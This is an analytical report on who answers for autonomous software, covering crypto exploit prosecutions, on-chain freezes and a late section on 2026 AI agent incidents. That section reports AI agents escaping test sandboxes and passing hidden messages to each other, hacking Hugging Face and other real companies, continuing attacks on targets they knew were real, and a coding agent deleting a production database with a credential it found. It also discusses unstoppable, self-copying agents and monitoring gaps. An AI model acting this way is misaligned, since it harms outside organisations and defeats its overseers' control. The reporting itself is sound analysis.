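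The brief also argues that the brothers had no fair warning that their conduct was criminal. It relies on *United States v. Matthews*, a 1986 case about a man who had not told shareholders that he was guilty of an uncharged crime. The appeals court held that his silence could not be a crime when no rule required him to disclose it. The fair-warning argument is weaker as a general defence, because Congress wrote the wire fraud statute broadly enough to cover new kinds of lies. It is much stronger against a charge that depends on an unwritten promise, because prosecutors must then identify where the promise came from.

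The jury heard three weeks of technical evidence and deliberated for three days without reaching a verdict. Some jurors were in tears, and they told Judge Jessica Clarke that the case had taken an emotional toll. She declared a mistrial on 7 November 2025 (Bloomberg Law, *MIT Grad Brothers Fraud Jury Unable to Reach a Verdict*, 2025). Within days, prosecutors asked for a new trial as early as February 2026 (Bloomberg Law, *MIT Crypto Brothers Should Face New Trial Next Year, US Says*, 2025).

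Clarke acquitted both brothers on 16 November 2026. According to extracts in The Jerusalem Post's *US judge acquits MIT-educated brothers in $25 million cryptocurrency heist case*, she found that the brothers had not misrepresented anything in their trades and had not been trading on "a regulated market with rules prohibiting this conduct". The laundering charge failed along with the fraud charges. She added that she was not deciding whether the brothers had acted morally or whether they had committed a crime that prosecutors had not charged.

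The Peraire-Buenos' acquittal is more secure than Eisenberg's. A jury had convicted Eisenberg before the judge acquitted him, so prosecutors can appeal, and an appeals court could restore the verdict without a second trial. The Peraire-Buenos' jury deadlocked, and the Supreme Court held in *United States v. Martin Linen Supply Co.* (1977) that prosecutors cannot appeal when a judge acquits after a deadlock. The same rule would protect Roman Storm if Judge Failla acquits him on his two deadlocked counts, but not on the count on which his jury convicted him. If prosecutors win Eisenberg's appeal, future defendants could still find it harder to rely on Clarke's reasoning.

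### The Uranium Finance conviction

Spalletta, a cybersecurity consultant from Maryland, exploited bugs in the smart contracts of Uranium Finance, a decentralised exchange, to take about $53 million. A Manhattan jury convicted him on 7 October 2026 after about two hours of deliberation (Law360, *Cyber Consultant Convicted Of $53M Uranium Finance Heist*). The charges were computer fraud and money laundering (McClallen, 2026, *Maryland Man Convicted of $50M Crypto Heist That Funded Black Lotus*). Black Lotus is a rare trading card from the game *Magic: The Gathering*.

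Spalletta's defence began close to "code is law". In July, he told the judge that the charges were faulty because he had done nothing malicious with the exchange's code (Law360's *No Hack Involved In Alleged $53M Crypto Heist, Judge Hears*). When the trial opened, his lawyers said prosecutors would not be able to show "whose fingers were on the keyboard" (Law360's *CyberSec Pro Stole $53M In Uranium Finance Heist, Jury Told*). A defendant may argue both that he did not do it and that it was no crime, but the combination is awkward in front of a jury, and it became more so when prosecutors produced chat messages in which Spalletta appeared to say "I did a crypto heist" (Law360's *Uranium Finance Jury Sees 'I Did A Crypto Heist' Chat*).

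In closing arguments, Spalletta's lawyers focused on the computer fraud charge and argued that taking the money had not "damaged" the exchange, according to Law360's *Uranium Heist Didn't 'Damage' Crypto Exchange, Jury Hears*. The federal computer fraud statute gives this argument some support, because it defines damage as any impairment to the integrity or availability of data, a program, a system or information, and does not list money. If Spalletta changed none of the code and the smart contracts ran as written, his lawyers could say that nothing was impaired.

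Prosecutors made a practical argument for damage, saying the theft had put an end to Uranium Finance (Law360's *Feds Wrap Up Case In $53M Uranium Finance Theft Trial*). An exchange with no money in it is not usefully available to its customers. The balances are also data, and Spalletta's transactions changed them in a way the developers never intended. But every ordinary withdrawal changes the balances too, so a court has to explain why one withdrawal is damage and another is not. An appeal would probably depend on how the trial judge explained "damage" to the jury.

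### Why the Uranium verdict differs

The clearest difference is that prosecutors had to prove a lie for wire fraud, but would not have to for causing damage to a computer. Neither of the two judges who examined the evidence closely could find a lie. On this reading, Eisenberg and the Peraire-Buenos benefited from the choice of charge, and Clarke came close to saying so when she mentioned uncharged crimes.

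The computer fraud statute has limits of its own, which may be why prosecutors did not always use it. Parts of it punish access without permission, and anybody may call a public smart contract. The DeFi Education Fund's brief cites *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), in which the Supreme Court cleared a police officer of computer fraud because he was entitled to use the database he had searched in exchange for money. The brief argues that prosecutors should not use wire fraud to escape such limits. Judging by the closing arguments, Spalletta's prosecutors avoided the problem by charging him with causing damage, so it mattered less whether he was allowed to use the exchange.

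The place of trial decided two of the three charges against Eisenberg, but it doesn't reliably predict who will escape punishment. Prosecutors can usually bring the case where the defendant was during the exploit, and they can also look for better evidence of a link to New York.

The defendants' conduct after the exploits mattered mainly as evidence. Spalletta's chat messages helped show who had taken the money and what he thought of it. Such evidence cannot replace a missing element of the crime. The laundering charge against the Peraire-Buenos, for example, fails if the money did not come from a crime. A jury convicted Eisenberg even though he had publicly claimed that his trades were legal.

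Three cases are too few to establish a rule. Spalletta's conviction is only two months old, and Judge Subramanian overturned Eisenberg's after about a year. Jurors have been more willing than judges to treat an exploit as a crime, since one jury convicted on wire fraud and another could not agree on whether to acquit.

None of these prosecutions required anyone to control the software. People could pause Mango Markets, and traders owned the bots that lost money to the Peraire-Buenos, but nobody controls Ethereum itself. Investigators had to find out who had sent the transactions, a point Spalletta disputed until the end. They did not have to decide whether a program was a person or somebody's property, because the defendants were the people accused of taking the money.

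## Cases in which on-chain funds or programs were frozen, halted or reversed

Prosecutors usually catch the people behind an exploit long after the money has moved. Web hosts, stablecoin issuers, holders of administrator keys and validators can intervene much sooner, and all of them have done so. A web host or an issuer can act alone, but the program keeps running. Validators can block transactions altogether, but many of them have to agree, and a complete halt also blocks transactions by people uninvolved in the dispute.

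### Removing the website and the code

The code-hosting site GitHub suspended Roman Semenov's account on 8 August 2022, the day OFAC sanctioned the mixer Tornado Cash. Semenov asked in a tweet, "Is writing an open source code illegal now?" (quoted in BNN Bloomberg, 2022). In the following days, GitHub removed Tornado Cash's code, and the mixer's website, governance pages and chat server went offline, according to Web3 is Going Just Great, Molly White's website about crypto mishaps.

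GitHub went further than the listing required when it suspended Semenov's account, because OFAC had not listed him. GitHub said that it examines sanctions carefully so that users are not affected "beyond what is required by law". But a company like GitHub has little reason to take chances, because a sanctions violation can bring heavy penalties, while suspending a programmer's account does the company little harm. The website was already gone by 13 September, when, as the law firm Ropes & Gray noted, OFAC issued guidance for ordinary users.

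The removals did not stop the mixer. Users reposted the code almost immediately, and anyone able to call the pools directly could still deposit and withdraw. The later order against Ooki DAO's website had the same limitation.

### Freezing the tokens

Stablecoin issuers could do more, because they control their tokens at any address. Also on 8 August 2022, Centre, the consortium behind the stablecoin USDC, froze the USDC at 38 addresses, The Defiant reported. That number matches OFAC's list. Circle, which had founded Centre with the exchange Coinbase, said its compliance systems had worked.

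Circle froze at least 75,000 USDC in sanctioned Tornado Cash wallets, according to The Block's *Circle freezes USDC funds in Tornado Cash's US Treasury-sanctioned wallets*, a tiny fraction of the billions of dollars that had gone through the mixer. One of the frozen addresses was the mixer's USDC pool, so people who had deposited there for ordinary reasons probably could not get their money back. The ether pools kept working because ether has no issuer to freeze it.

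Fortune (2022) reported that Tether, which issues the largest stablecoin, declined to freeze the same addresses and called such a step reckless. Tether does not oppose all freezes. *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols* (Elem and Talmon, 2026), a comparison of emergency interventions on blockchains, reports that in January 2026 the company froze $182 million in wallets linked to Venezuela's state oil company.

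In a much larger case, on 29 October 2026, thieves took about $6.36 billion from Binance, an exchange that holds its customers' funds. Tether froze 971 million of its tokens 37 minutes after the main theft, and Circle froze 823 million USDC three minutes later, according to Novaknown's *Binance's $6.36bn Hack* (2026). The total frozen had passed $2.5 billion by the next morning, according to Euronews' *Binance confirms major hack with more than $2.5bn frozen* (2026). Two days after the theft, the thieves still held about $2.4 billion in ether and bitcoin, which no issuer could freeze.

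Thieves can escape this kind of freeze if they exchange their stablecoins quickly enough. In September 2026 attackers stole $387.5 million from Bitget, another exchange, and the issuers froze only $318,000 of it, less than 0.1%. White explains in *Bitget crypto exchange hacked for $388 million, pauses withdrawals* that the attackers had exchanged most of the money for cryptocurrencies with no issuer.

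Binance says that courts in Abu Dhabi have since granted it a worldwide freezing order for $6.5 billion (DL News, *Binance obtains $6.5 billion freezing order for stolen crypto*). Two tracing firms blame North Korean hackers, who are unlikely to obey the order, but it will matter if the money reaches an intermediary. In a 2023 English case, for example, a judge told the exchange Huobi to transfer frozen cryptocurrency from two offshore accounts to England and Wales so that a fraud victim could enforce judgments against those assets (Debevoise, *Commercial Court Orders Crypto Exchange to Transfer Frozen Assets into Jurisdiction*, 2023).

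### A court order to the holders of the keys

A court can also order the people who hold a program's administrator keys to use them. On 2 February 2022 a thief took ether worth more than $300 million from Wormhole, a program for moving crypto assets between blockchains. Jump Crypto, a trading firm that backed Wormhole, replaced the money and kept looking for the thief. The thief later moved much of the ether into smart contracts belonging to Oasis, a front end for the lending program MakerDAO.

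On 21 February 2023 the High Court of England and Wales ordered Oasis to take "all necessary steps" to retrieve the assets, according to an Oasis statement published by Blockworks. Oasis used its keys to change a smart contract, apparently on the same day, and Jump recovered about $140 million after paying off the thief's loans. MakerDAO's own lending program kept running as before.

The court does not seem to have published its reasons, so similar English cases are the best guide to the legal basis. In a 2022 case about stolen non-fungible tokens (unique digital collectibles), the High Court treated the tokens as property and granted an injunction against the unknown thieves. According to CMS's *English High Court treats Non-Fungible Tokens as legal property in fraud case*, the claimant had to show that there was a serious issue to try and that the balance of convenience favoured an order.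 The judge thought the balance clearly favoured one, because the thieves might otherwise pass the tokens through so many accounts that the owner could never trace them.

This approach is compatible with Judge Willett's ruling on Tornado Cash, because the English court was protecting someone's ether, not claiming power over ownerless code. The court also directed its order to a company, Oasis, that had the keys needed to carry it out. If Oasis had destroyed those keys beforehand, the court would have had to direct its order to someone else.

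Web3 is Going Just Great recorded that Oasis also said the recovery was possible only because of a "previously unknown vulnerability" in the design of its administrator access. Oasis had not known everything its keys allowed it to do, so a company may answer honestly but incorrectly when a regulator asks whether it controls a program.

### Freezes and halts by validators

On 22 May 2025 a thief exploited an error in the smart contracts of Cetus, the largest decentralised exchange on the blockchain Sui, and took about $223 million. The thief got away with roughly $60 million. Sui's validators then changed a settings file on their computers to make them ignore transactions from the thief's two addresses, which froze about $160 million, according to Blockworks' *$160M in stolen funds puts Sui’s decentralization to the test*. The validators did this without a vote, and everyone else could still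 use Sui as usual.

A transaction on Sui needs the approval of validators with more than two-thirds of the stake, the coins they and their backers have put up as collateral. So validators with just over a third can block it. Chainflow, a company that runs one of the validators, put the number of operators needed to block a transaction at 19.

Returning the money was harder, because a transfer normally requires the owner's private key, and the thief had the keys. Mysten Labs, the company that developed Sui, proposed letting a chosen recovery transaction skip this check, but users objected and it withdrew the idea within hours. A few days later the validators voted on a narrower version, which let one specified address act for the thief in two transactions fixed in advance. The Sui Foundation's *Response to the Cetus Incident* (2025) reports that validators with 90.9 per cent of the stake voted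 yes. The vote opened on 27 May and closed on 29 May, a week after the theft. The money was to go to a wallet with six keys, two each for Cetus, the Foundation and the security firm OtterSec, and any four keys could release it.

The Foundation, which supports the network's development, told Blockworks that it could not block addresses or control validators. It also left its own stake out of the vote count. But Chainflow pointed out that many validators hold a lot of stake from the Foundation, and called this a potential conflict of interest. A validator might hesitate to vote against a large backer even if the backer's coins don't count.

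Sui's validators were able to single out two addresses, but validators elsewhere have stopped a whole chain. In October 2022 they halted BNB Chain after a $570 million exploit. The halt limited the loss but also suspended unrelated business. In September 2026 somebody bought enough governance tokens on Neutron, a blockchain that was winding down, to win a vote and take over two programs holding $9.5 million. Validators paused Neutron and then Cosmos Hub, a connected network. Cosmos Hub was down for about 24 hours, according to White's *Projects on the defunct Neutron chain lose $1.8 million to governance attack*. During that time its validators moved 1.73 million ATOM, the network's own coin, from the attacker's wallet to one that a group of validator companies controls. About $1.8 million had already reached Ethereum.

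Some networks leave such decisions to a small council. Arbitrum, which runs on top of Ethereum, has a Security Council. On 20 April 2026, the council froze 30,766 ether, worth about $71 million, two days after thieves took about $292 million from a program called KelpDAO. It had worked with law enforcement, according to Miller's *Arbitrum Security Council Freezes Funds After KelpDAO Exploit* (2026). On 30 October, the council took 8,425 ether and 74.6 million of Arbitrum's own tokens from an address linked to the Binance theft (Basis Desk, *Arbitrum Council Freezes Binance Exploit Funds*, 2026). These were worth about $31 million at early November prices, or half of one per cent of what Binance had lost.

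### Ethereum's reversal of 2016

The most drastic intervention, and one of the earliest, followed an attack on The DAO, an investment fund on Ethereum whose members voted on what to finance. In June 2016 an attacker exploited a flaw in its code and diverted about 3.6 million ether, then worth roughly $50 million and about a third of what the fund had raised. The DAO's code kept the attacker from moving the ether again for about four weeks, which gave Ethereum's developers and users time to argue about what to do.

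On 20 July most of the network's operators switched to new software that moved the fund's ether, including the attacker's share, to a smart contract from which investors could claim it back. Everybody else's transactions stood, although people often call the change a rollback. It was a hard fork, meaning that computers running the old software could no longer share a common record with those running the new.

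Nobody could force operators to switch, and a minority kept the old software because they thought a blockchain should never be rewritten. On their network, which survives as Ethereum Classic, the attacker still had the ether. Anyone who had owned ether before the split now owned coins on both networks, and every existing smart contract was on both.

Jakobson compares the Sui vote with these events in *Sui Validators Vote to Restore $162 Million to Hacked Cetus Users*. Sui did not split, probably in part for technical reasons. In 2016 even a small group of Ethereum's operators could continue the old record by themselves, whereas Sui's dissenters had less than a tenth of the stake and could not have approved any transaction without rewriting more of the rules. A more recent hard fork, on Gnosis Chain in December 2025, recovered $9.4 million that operators had already frozen. It took about 30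 days, according to Elem and Talmon.

On 25 July 2017, a year after the operators had emptied The DAO, the US SEC (2017) warned in a report that "virtual" organisations that sell digital assets have to follow securities law. It found that The DAO's tokens were securities, but brought no charges. It treated The DAO as an unincorporated organisation that could issue securities, and the CFTC took a similar view when it sued Ooki DAO five years later. The SEC also thought that the investors' votes gave them little real control, partly because people chosen by the organisers decided which proposals could go to a vote. It described the hard fork without saying whether the fork had been lawful.

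### Emergency powers and lawful users

All of these powers work equally well against people who have stolen nothing. David Rodriguez of Blockworks Advisory called the Sui freeze a "slippery slope", and other critics feared that regulators could compel validators to freeze funds again. Marc Zeller, a prominent figure at the lending program Aave, said Aave would never operate on Sui.

Issuers' past actions give the worry some support. Circle's 2022 freeze affected everyone with money in the mixer's USDC pool, and an appeals court later held that OFAC had no authority to block immutable pools. Elem and Talmon also list a freeze of about $107 million in tokens by World Liberty Financial, a crypto company that members of the Trump family helped found. The tokens belonged to Justin Sun, one of the company's largest investors, who publicly disputed the freeze.

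Neutron is a harder case. The attacker had bought tokens on the market and won a vote, as the rules allowed. The validators were probably right to treat the result as theft, since no honest voter would have handed over other people's deposits. But in a less clear case, such as a hostile takeover that half the members welcome, a group of validator companies would decide who owns the money without hearing from either side.

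Supporters of emergency powers answer that refusing to act also harms lawful users, and the exploit of the trading program Balancer in November 2025 supports this view. Its developers had given some pools a pause function that expired after a fixed period, so that the pools would eventually become immutable. The team paused newer pools during the attack, but the period had ended for the older ones, and nobody could stop the theft there. Elem and Talmon treat this as a warning against letting such powers lapse before the code has proved reliable. The case allows an unusually direct comparison because the same attack hit similar pools that differed in whether anyone could stop them.

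Chainflow adds that validators on any network can ignore an address if enough of them agree. If so, a community's only choice is whether to write rules for such cases beforehand or improvise. A survey by the exchange Bybit found built-in freezing functions on 16 of 166 blockchains, and another 19 that could add them with small changes. VeChain, one of the chains Bybit named, objected that it had only a blocklist, which its community had authorised by vote. By Chainflow's reasoning, Bybit's count matters less than how many operators on each chain would have to cooperate to block an address.

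Elem and Talmon want communities to publish their criteria in advance, target particular addresses instead of whole chains, and make emergency mandates expire unless voters renew them. They found no sign that narrow interventions work less well. The median time to contain an exploit was 90 minutes for narrow interventions and 114 minutes for those that affected a whole program or network. Some projects already show restraint. After a theft from the Flow blockchain in December 2025, its operators restricted 1,060 accounts, fewer than one in ten thousand. The project behind the StakeWise program used special powers to recover $20.7 million after the Balancer exploit, then started a vote on giving them up.

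These safeguards protect users from the people who hold the powers, but they do less against a government. If a council can freeze one address, a court can order it to freeze another, whatever criteria the council has published. Oasis had no policy of emptying customers' accounts, but it complied with the High Court's order. The only complete protection against such orders is to have no keys, and Balancer's older pools show how costly that can be. Israel has repeatedly renewed its state of emergency since 1948, a precedent that Elem and Talmon mention and that should concern supporters of their position.

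A more promising compromise is to separate freezing money from taking it. Freezing has to be fast, and small groups act faster. In the 52 interventions that Elem and Talmon examined most closely, keyholders typically needed about 30 minutes and councils 60 to 90 minutes, while votes took days or weeks. Votes had the highest success rate, 88 per cent, but only five interventions used them, and in several of those somebody had already frozen the money.

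Transferring frozen funds to new owners deserves more time and a wider group of decision-makers than freezing them, because a mistaken freeze can be lifted but transferred money is hard to get back. Sui froze the funds first and then voted on recovering them, but it hurried the vote. Chainflow, which had joined the freeze and voted for the recovery, thought 48 hours was too short for validators to decide, tell the people who had staked coins with them, and let those people move their coins if they disagreed. A longer vote would have made Cetus's customers wait longer for their money, but the thief could not have moved the frozen funds in the meantime.

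## AI agents that acted outside their operators' control, and how regulators responded

In several incidents in 2026, AI agents under test at the AI developers OpenAI and Anthropic broke into the systems of other organisations. The people running the tests could end the tests at any time, but for days or even months they did not know that anything had gone wrong. In the blockchain cases, by contrast, investigators could usually see what the software was doing but struggled to find somebody who could stop it.

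### OpenAI's models and Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could attack computer systems. In the test, an agent has to exploit a weakness in a piece of software and retrieve a hidden answer. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company ran it without some of its usual safeguards to find out the most the models could do. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access.

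The 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and some of those may have no known solution. Agents stuck on these tasks began to look for answers elsewhere. They used flaws in OpenAI's systems to reach the internet and leave each other messages, then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Most of this activity came from a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model, had a smaller part. Its agents copied some private test data from Hugging Face into a public dataset.

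The agents gained nothing by this. Most already had the right answer, but they had read a public description of the test and inferred that the grader would also check how they had found the answer, which OpenAI's version did not do.

Some agents refused to take part, and one called the intrusion "clearly unethical" in its written reasoning. Another paused because it had no authorisation to attack Hugging Face, then continued when a third agent posted "GO", although no person had authorised the attack.

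Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first, through monitoring that itself uses AI, and published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July. The agents had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but the company found no tampering with the models it offers to the public. It closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced credentials and reported the attack to law enforcement. It still did not know whose agents they were. When its staff tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, the models' safeguards blocked the requests, so the staff ran a freely downloadable model on their own computers.

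Odd activity on OpenAI's own network set off its security alert on 19 July, three days after that disclosure and eight days after the agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers. The company began stopping the tests that day, linked the activity to Hugging Face on 20 July and announced the incident on 21 July. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *OpenAI's rogue AI agents hacked a private company*, claims that OpenAI found out only when the FBI called on 18 or 19 July. That is possible, since Hugging Face had already contacted law enforcement, but it is unconfirmed. In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) credited its own security team.

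OpenAI had missed earlier chances. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using the improvised message board and noticed forbidden internet access. On 4 July, the agents' activity crashed an internal server. Security staff repaired the server and testing resumed. The repair happened to erase the messages, and the managers handling the crash did not know about the message board or what it meant.

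OpenAI says that its current system for monitoring models' written reasoning would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach. At the time, it used such monitoring on much of its other work, but not on these tests. The claim is plausible but benefits from hindsight, because OpenAI improved its monitors using what it learned from the incident. An alert also has to reach somebody who understands it, and the team's observation in May apparently never reached such a person.

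The known harm was modest for an intrusion of this size. Besides breaking into Hugging Face, the agents used credentials exposed online to access four accounts on other services. OpenAI reported no effect on its own customers' data. It restricted access to the research model, paused some training and kept its largest planned training run on hold.

### Anthropic's three incidents

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models broke into the real systems of three organisations in six of those runs. The earliest incidents happened in April.

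Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking skills, provided the test environment. Claude's task was to break into a fictional company's network and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Claude was told that everything was simulated and that it had no internet access, but the internet connection was open because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular.

In four of the runs, the fictional company shared its name with a real website, and Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company. It took credentials and reached a database containing several hundred rows of live data. In all four, the model eventually wrote in its reasoning that the target was real, but it never stopped for that reason.

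In another run, Claude Mythos 5 put malicious software on a public site, and 15 real systems ran it. One belonged to a security company, and the model took and used that company's credentials. The site's security system removed the software after about an hour.

The last incident involved an unreleased research model, which broke into a company's application and stopped once it concluded that the target was real. Anthropic notes that this was its newest model and that the oldest had behaved worst, but cautions against drawing strong conclusions from three incidents that were not designed as a comparison.

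Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests on 23 July, the day the review began, and notified the three organisations four days later. The two it reached had not noticed the break-ins. All three break-ins might have stayed unknown if OpenAI had not gone public.

In July Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, in which a model doesn't behave as its developers want. A month later, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic put more of the blame on the models. It said they may have interpreted evidence in ways that let them keep believing they were in a simulation, and that they were willing to do harm to finish a narrow task. This second account fits the facts better, because the open connection explains how Claude reached real companies but not why Opus 4.7 carried on after recognising one.

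Tests at the UK government's AI Security Institute also count against a purely operational explanation. The institute had deliberately given its agents internet access so they could download tools, and had told them which simulated networks to attack. It found 19 events in which agents went beyond the test. OpenAI (2026) attributes two to GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest to another company's models. Anthropic has confirmed that Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during the tests.

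The institute's monitoring detected unusual data transfers on 28 July, three days after the test began, and staff contained the activity within about an hour. That was much faster than at either company. But the institute had not told the agents what internet use was allowed, which it considers a possible cause.

Irregular's environment also misled an OpenAI model, which attacked a real website that had the same name as a fictional target. Anthropic now asks outside testers to check before every test that the environment is sealed, and to monitor the agents as they work. It also wants limits phrased as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet". The old wording described the environment, so an agent that found a working connection knew the description was wrong but had no rule against using the connection.

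### The deletion at PocketOS

These tests are a poor guide to how often ordinary customers will encounter such behaviour. OpenAI found that its models can be more than a hundred times less likely to break into infrastructure during ExploitGym when they run with the instructions and software used in ChatGPT. But an agent can cause serious damage without breaking into anything.

*Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) describes an incident in late April 2026 at PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses. A Cursor coding agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was working in a staging environment, a copy of the system where developers try out changes. When it ran into a problem with a credential, it found another credential for PocketOS's cloud provider in an unrelated file. It used that credential to delete the storage volume that held PocketOS's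 live database.

The credential was valid, so the cloud provider's systems had no obvious basis for rejecting the request. Several companies contributed to the result: PocketOS left the credential where the agent could find it, Cursor built the agent, and Anthropic trained the model. Brinsa objects to saying that an agent like this "went rogue", because the phrase makes the software sound like a disobedient employee and distracts from who gave it the power to delete things.

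### "Unstoppable autonomous agents"

OpenAI's agents ran on OpenAI's computers, so the company could stop them once it understood what was happening. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) considers what would happen if nobody could stop an agent. The review first appeared in June 2026 and comes from the Initiative for CryptoCurrencies and Contracts (IC3), a consortium of academic researchers.

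One paper introduces the term "unstoppable autonomous agents" for those that "cannot be shut down". Such agents may have cryptocurrency wallets, social media accounts and other tools. Someone could release one deliberately, perhaps with malicious intent, or an agent built to provide a service could escape its test environment and copy itself.

The review gives no example of such an agent. Its evidence is that the necessary abilities are improving:

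- METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found that the length of the tasks agents can complete on their own had doubled about every seven months since 2019.
- Pan and colleagues found that existing models could make a working copy of themselves on the same machine.
- Black and colleagues found that models could do many of the steps needed to spread to outside computers but could not complete the whole process. Identity checks were a particular obstacle.

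The last finding may already be out of date. In the summer's tests, agents opened accounts with real outside services and used accounts that belonged to other people. None became unstoppable, however, and Anthropic says none of its models copied itself out of the test or deliberately tried to escape.

The definition is also hard to meet, because an agent that holds its own money still needs a computer to run on, and whoever owns that computer can turn it off. To be unstoppable, the agent would have to keep finding new computers faster than people could shut down the old ones, or run where nobody was willing or able to intervene. An immutable smart contract is permanent in this way from the start, because validators keep it available whether or not anyone maintains it.

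Allen and colleagues make few firm recommendations. They doubt that reputation systems, in which agents build a public record of good behaviour, would be enough, because a bad reputation comes only after the harm. They suggest limiting how much an agent can spend and how often it can transact, and adding "circuit breakers" that suspend its permissions when it behaves unusually. These measures would suit an agent whose owner wants to keep it under control, but someone who wanted an agent to be unstoppable would avoid any service that imposed them. Allen and colleagues describe how to detect and shut down such an agent as an open research question.

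The review discusses who the "operator" is, and whom the law should hold responsible, when an agent pays for, sets up and runs a service on someone's behalf. It draws on the case against Roman Storm, which it traces to FinCEN's 2019 guidance that some mixers are money transmitters. But Storm's conviction depended on what he knew, and prosecutors might not find anyone who knew what an autonomous agent was doing at the time.

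### What regulators have done

No authority appears to have sued, charged or sanctioned an AI agent itself, and none has announced a penalty or criminal charge against OpenAI or Anthropic over the summer's incidents. The main official response has been an investigation by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection and competition agency.

The FTC opened the investigation over the summer and confirmed it on 30 September, according to Bot Mutiny's *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks* (2026), which summarises reports by two American broadcasters. The agency is looking into possible unfair or deceptive acts and has not found any wrongdoing. In mid-October it subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic for documents about the safety incidents (Curi, 2026, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*).

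Capelouto and Gold (2026), in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR*, list METR as a subject of the investigation, while Bot Mutiny mentions it only as an organisation the FTC planned to ask for information. The difference matters because outside testers may be less willing to examine AI incidents if doing so makes them subjects of an investigation. METR had helped to investigate the OpenAI incident and was in talks to review Anthropic's.

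FTC Chairman Andrew Ferguson discussed AI agents at a Reuters event on 25 September. Zweifel-Keegan reports in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem* that Ferguson sees human-sounding language about agents as an attempt to shield companies from liability. Ferguson said that if someone tells a tool to do something and it does it, nobody would ask, "Oh, what do we do about the tool?" He saw no need for new laws until existing ones proved insufficient.

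Ferguson's comparison is more convincing as a reason not to blame the agent than as an account of what happened. OpenAI told its agents to solve a set of exercises, not to attack Hugging Face, and it describes their behaviour as "dangerous actions that no human directed". A better argument for holding OpenAI responsible, even if no one ordered the break-in, is that its staff chose to give capable agents a task that was sometimes impossible, remove safeguards, leave the monitoring off and resume testing after a warning.

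Ferguson used to be much more reluctant to act against AI companies. In 2024, as a commissioner, he dissented from a settlement with Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake customer reviews. He argued that the FTC needed proof of substantial injury and should not punish a developer because other people might misuse a general-purpose tool. Under his leadership, the FTC cancelled the settlement at the end of 2025. His newer position is consistent with the old one in the summer's incidents, because OpenAI and Anthropic were using their own models and the break-ins were real. The PocketOS case would be harder for him to reconcile with his old position, because a customer was using somebody else's general-purpose tool.

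His own standard could also complicate the investigation. To call the companies' conduct unfair, the FTC would have to show how consumers were harmed, and the known victims were mostly businesses. A deception case might be easier. Leading AI developers made public safety commitments at the White House in the week the investigation became known, and Zweifel-Keegan points out that the FTC can act if they break them. The agency also has more experience with deception cases. Nair counted at least 13 FTC actions over AI between September 2024 and August 2026, all about misleading marketing (*The FTC Has Policed 13 AI Cases. None Target Agent Behavior*).

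Criminal prosecutors would face a different obstacle. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate subcommittee at about the same time that American hacking laws fit autonomous agents poorly because they require a person to have accessed a computer intentionally. Hugging Face's report to law enforcement has not led to any announced charges.

The CFTC, which sued Ooki DAO, is still asking the industry how it should deal with AI in derivatives markets. On 28 October its chairman, Michael Selig, acknowledged the risks of "agentic finance", the use of AI agents to trade or manage money, and promised a "grounded" approach, according to Law360's *CFTC's Selig Vows 'Grounded' Oversight Of Agentic Finance*. If an AI agent broke the rules while trading on a program like Ooki's, the CFTC would have to decide whether to pursue the customer who funded the agent, the company that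 built it or the people who ran the program.

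## Who answers for what an autonomous agent does

American and European law do not treat software as a person who can owe money. So when an AI agent causes a loss, a court has to find a person or company connected to it, as courts and regulators did in the blockchain cases.

| Who was named | Control they had | Legal ground | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado Cash, as an organisation of founders, developers and DAO | None over the immutable pools; votes on optional features | Sanctions on property under IEEPA | Appeals court held in 2024 that the pools were not property; Treasury delisted the mixer in 2025 |
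| Roman Storm | Ran the website; could not change the pools | Conspiracies to transmit criminal money, launder money and violate sanctions | Convicted on the first count; acquittal motion pending; retrial on the others due in April 2027 |
| Alexey Pertsev | Co-developer; could not change the pools | Dutch money-laundering law | Five years and four months; appeal pending |
| Keonne Rodriguez and William Hill (Samourai) | Coordinated each exchange; never held customers' bitcoin | Conspiracy to transmit criminal money | Guilty pleas; five and four years |
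| Zachary Coburn (EtherDelta) | Ran the exchange | Securities law | Settled for about $388,000 |
| bZeroX, Tom Bean and Kyle Kistner | Held the keys, then voted as token holders | Commodity Exchange Act; membership of an association | Settled for $250,000 |
| Ooki DAO | Members voted on the use of the keys | Commodity Exchange Act | Default judgment for $643,542 and removal of the website |
| Token holders in *Sarcuni* | Tokens that carried votes | Negligence and partnership | Main claim survived an early challenge |
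| Four investment firms in *Samuels* | Three allegedly helped to run Lido | Securities law and partnership | Three firms stayed in the case |
| Opyn, ZeroEx, Deridex and Uniswap Labs | Ran front ends or built the programs | Commodity Exchange Act | Settled for $100,000 to $250,000 each |
| Avraham Eisenberg | None; he used the program | Commodities fraud and manipulation, wire fraud | Judge overturned the jury's verdict; prosecutors have appealed |
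| Anton and James Peraire-Bueno | Ran validators; no control over the bots | Wire fraud and money laundering | Judge acquitted them |
| Jonathan Spalletta | None; he used the program | Computer fraud and money laundering | Jury convicted him |

The people who had to answer for a program had usually done more than write it. They held its keys, voted on how to use them, ran a website, collected fees or kept the service going after learning of a crime. Control over the program mattered much less in the cases against Eisenberg, the Peraire-Buenos and Spalletta, because prosecutors accused them of taking other people's money.

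Judge Willett's ruling on Tornado Cash is the clearest victory for autonomous code, but it concerned property, not anyone's guilt. No court in these cases has so far excused a developer because the software ran by itself.

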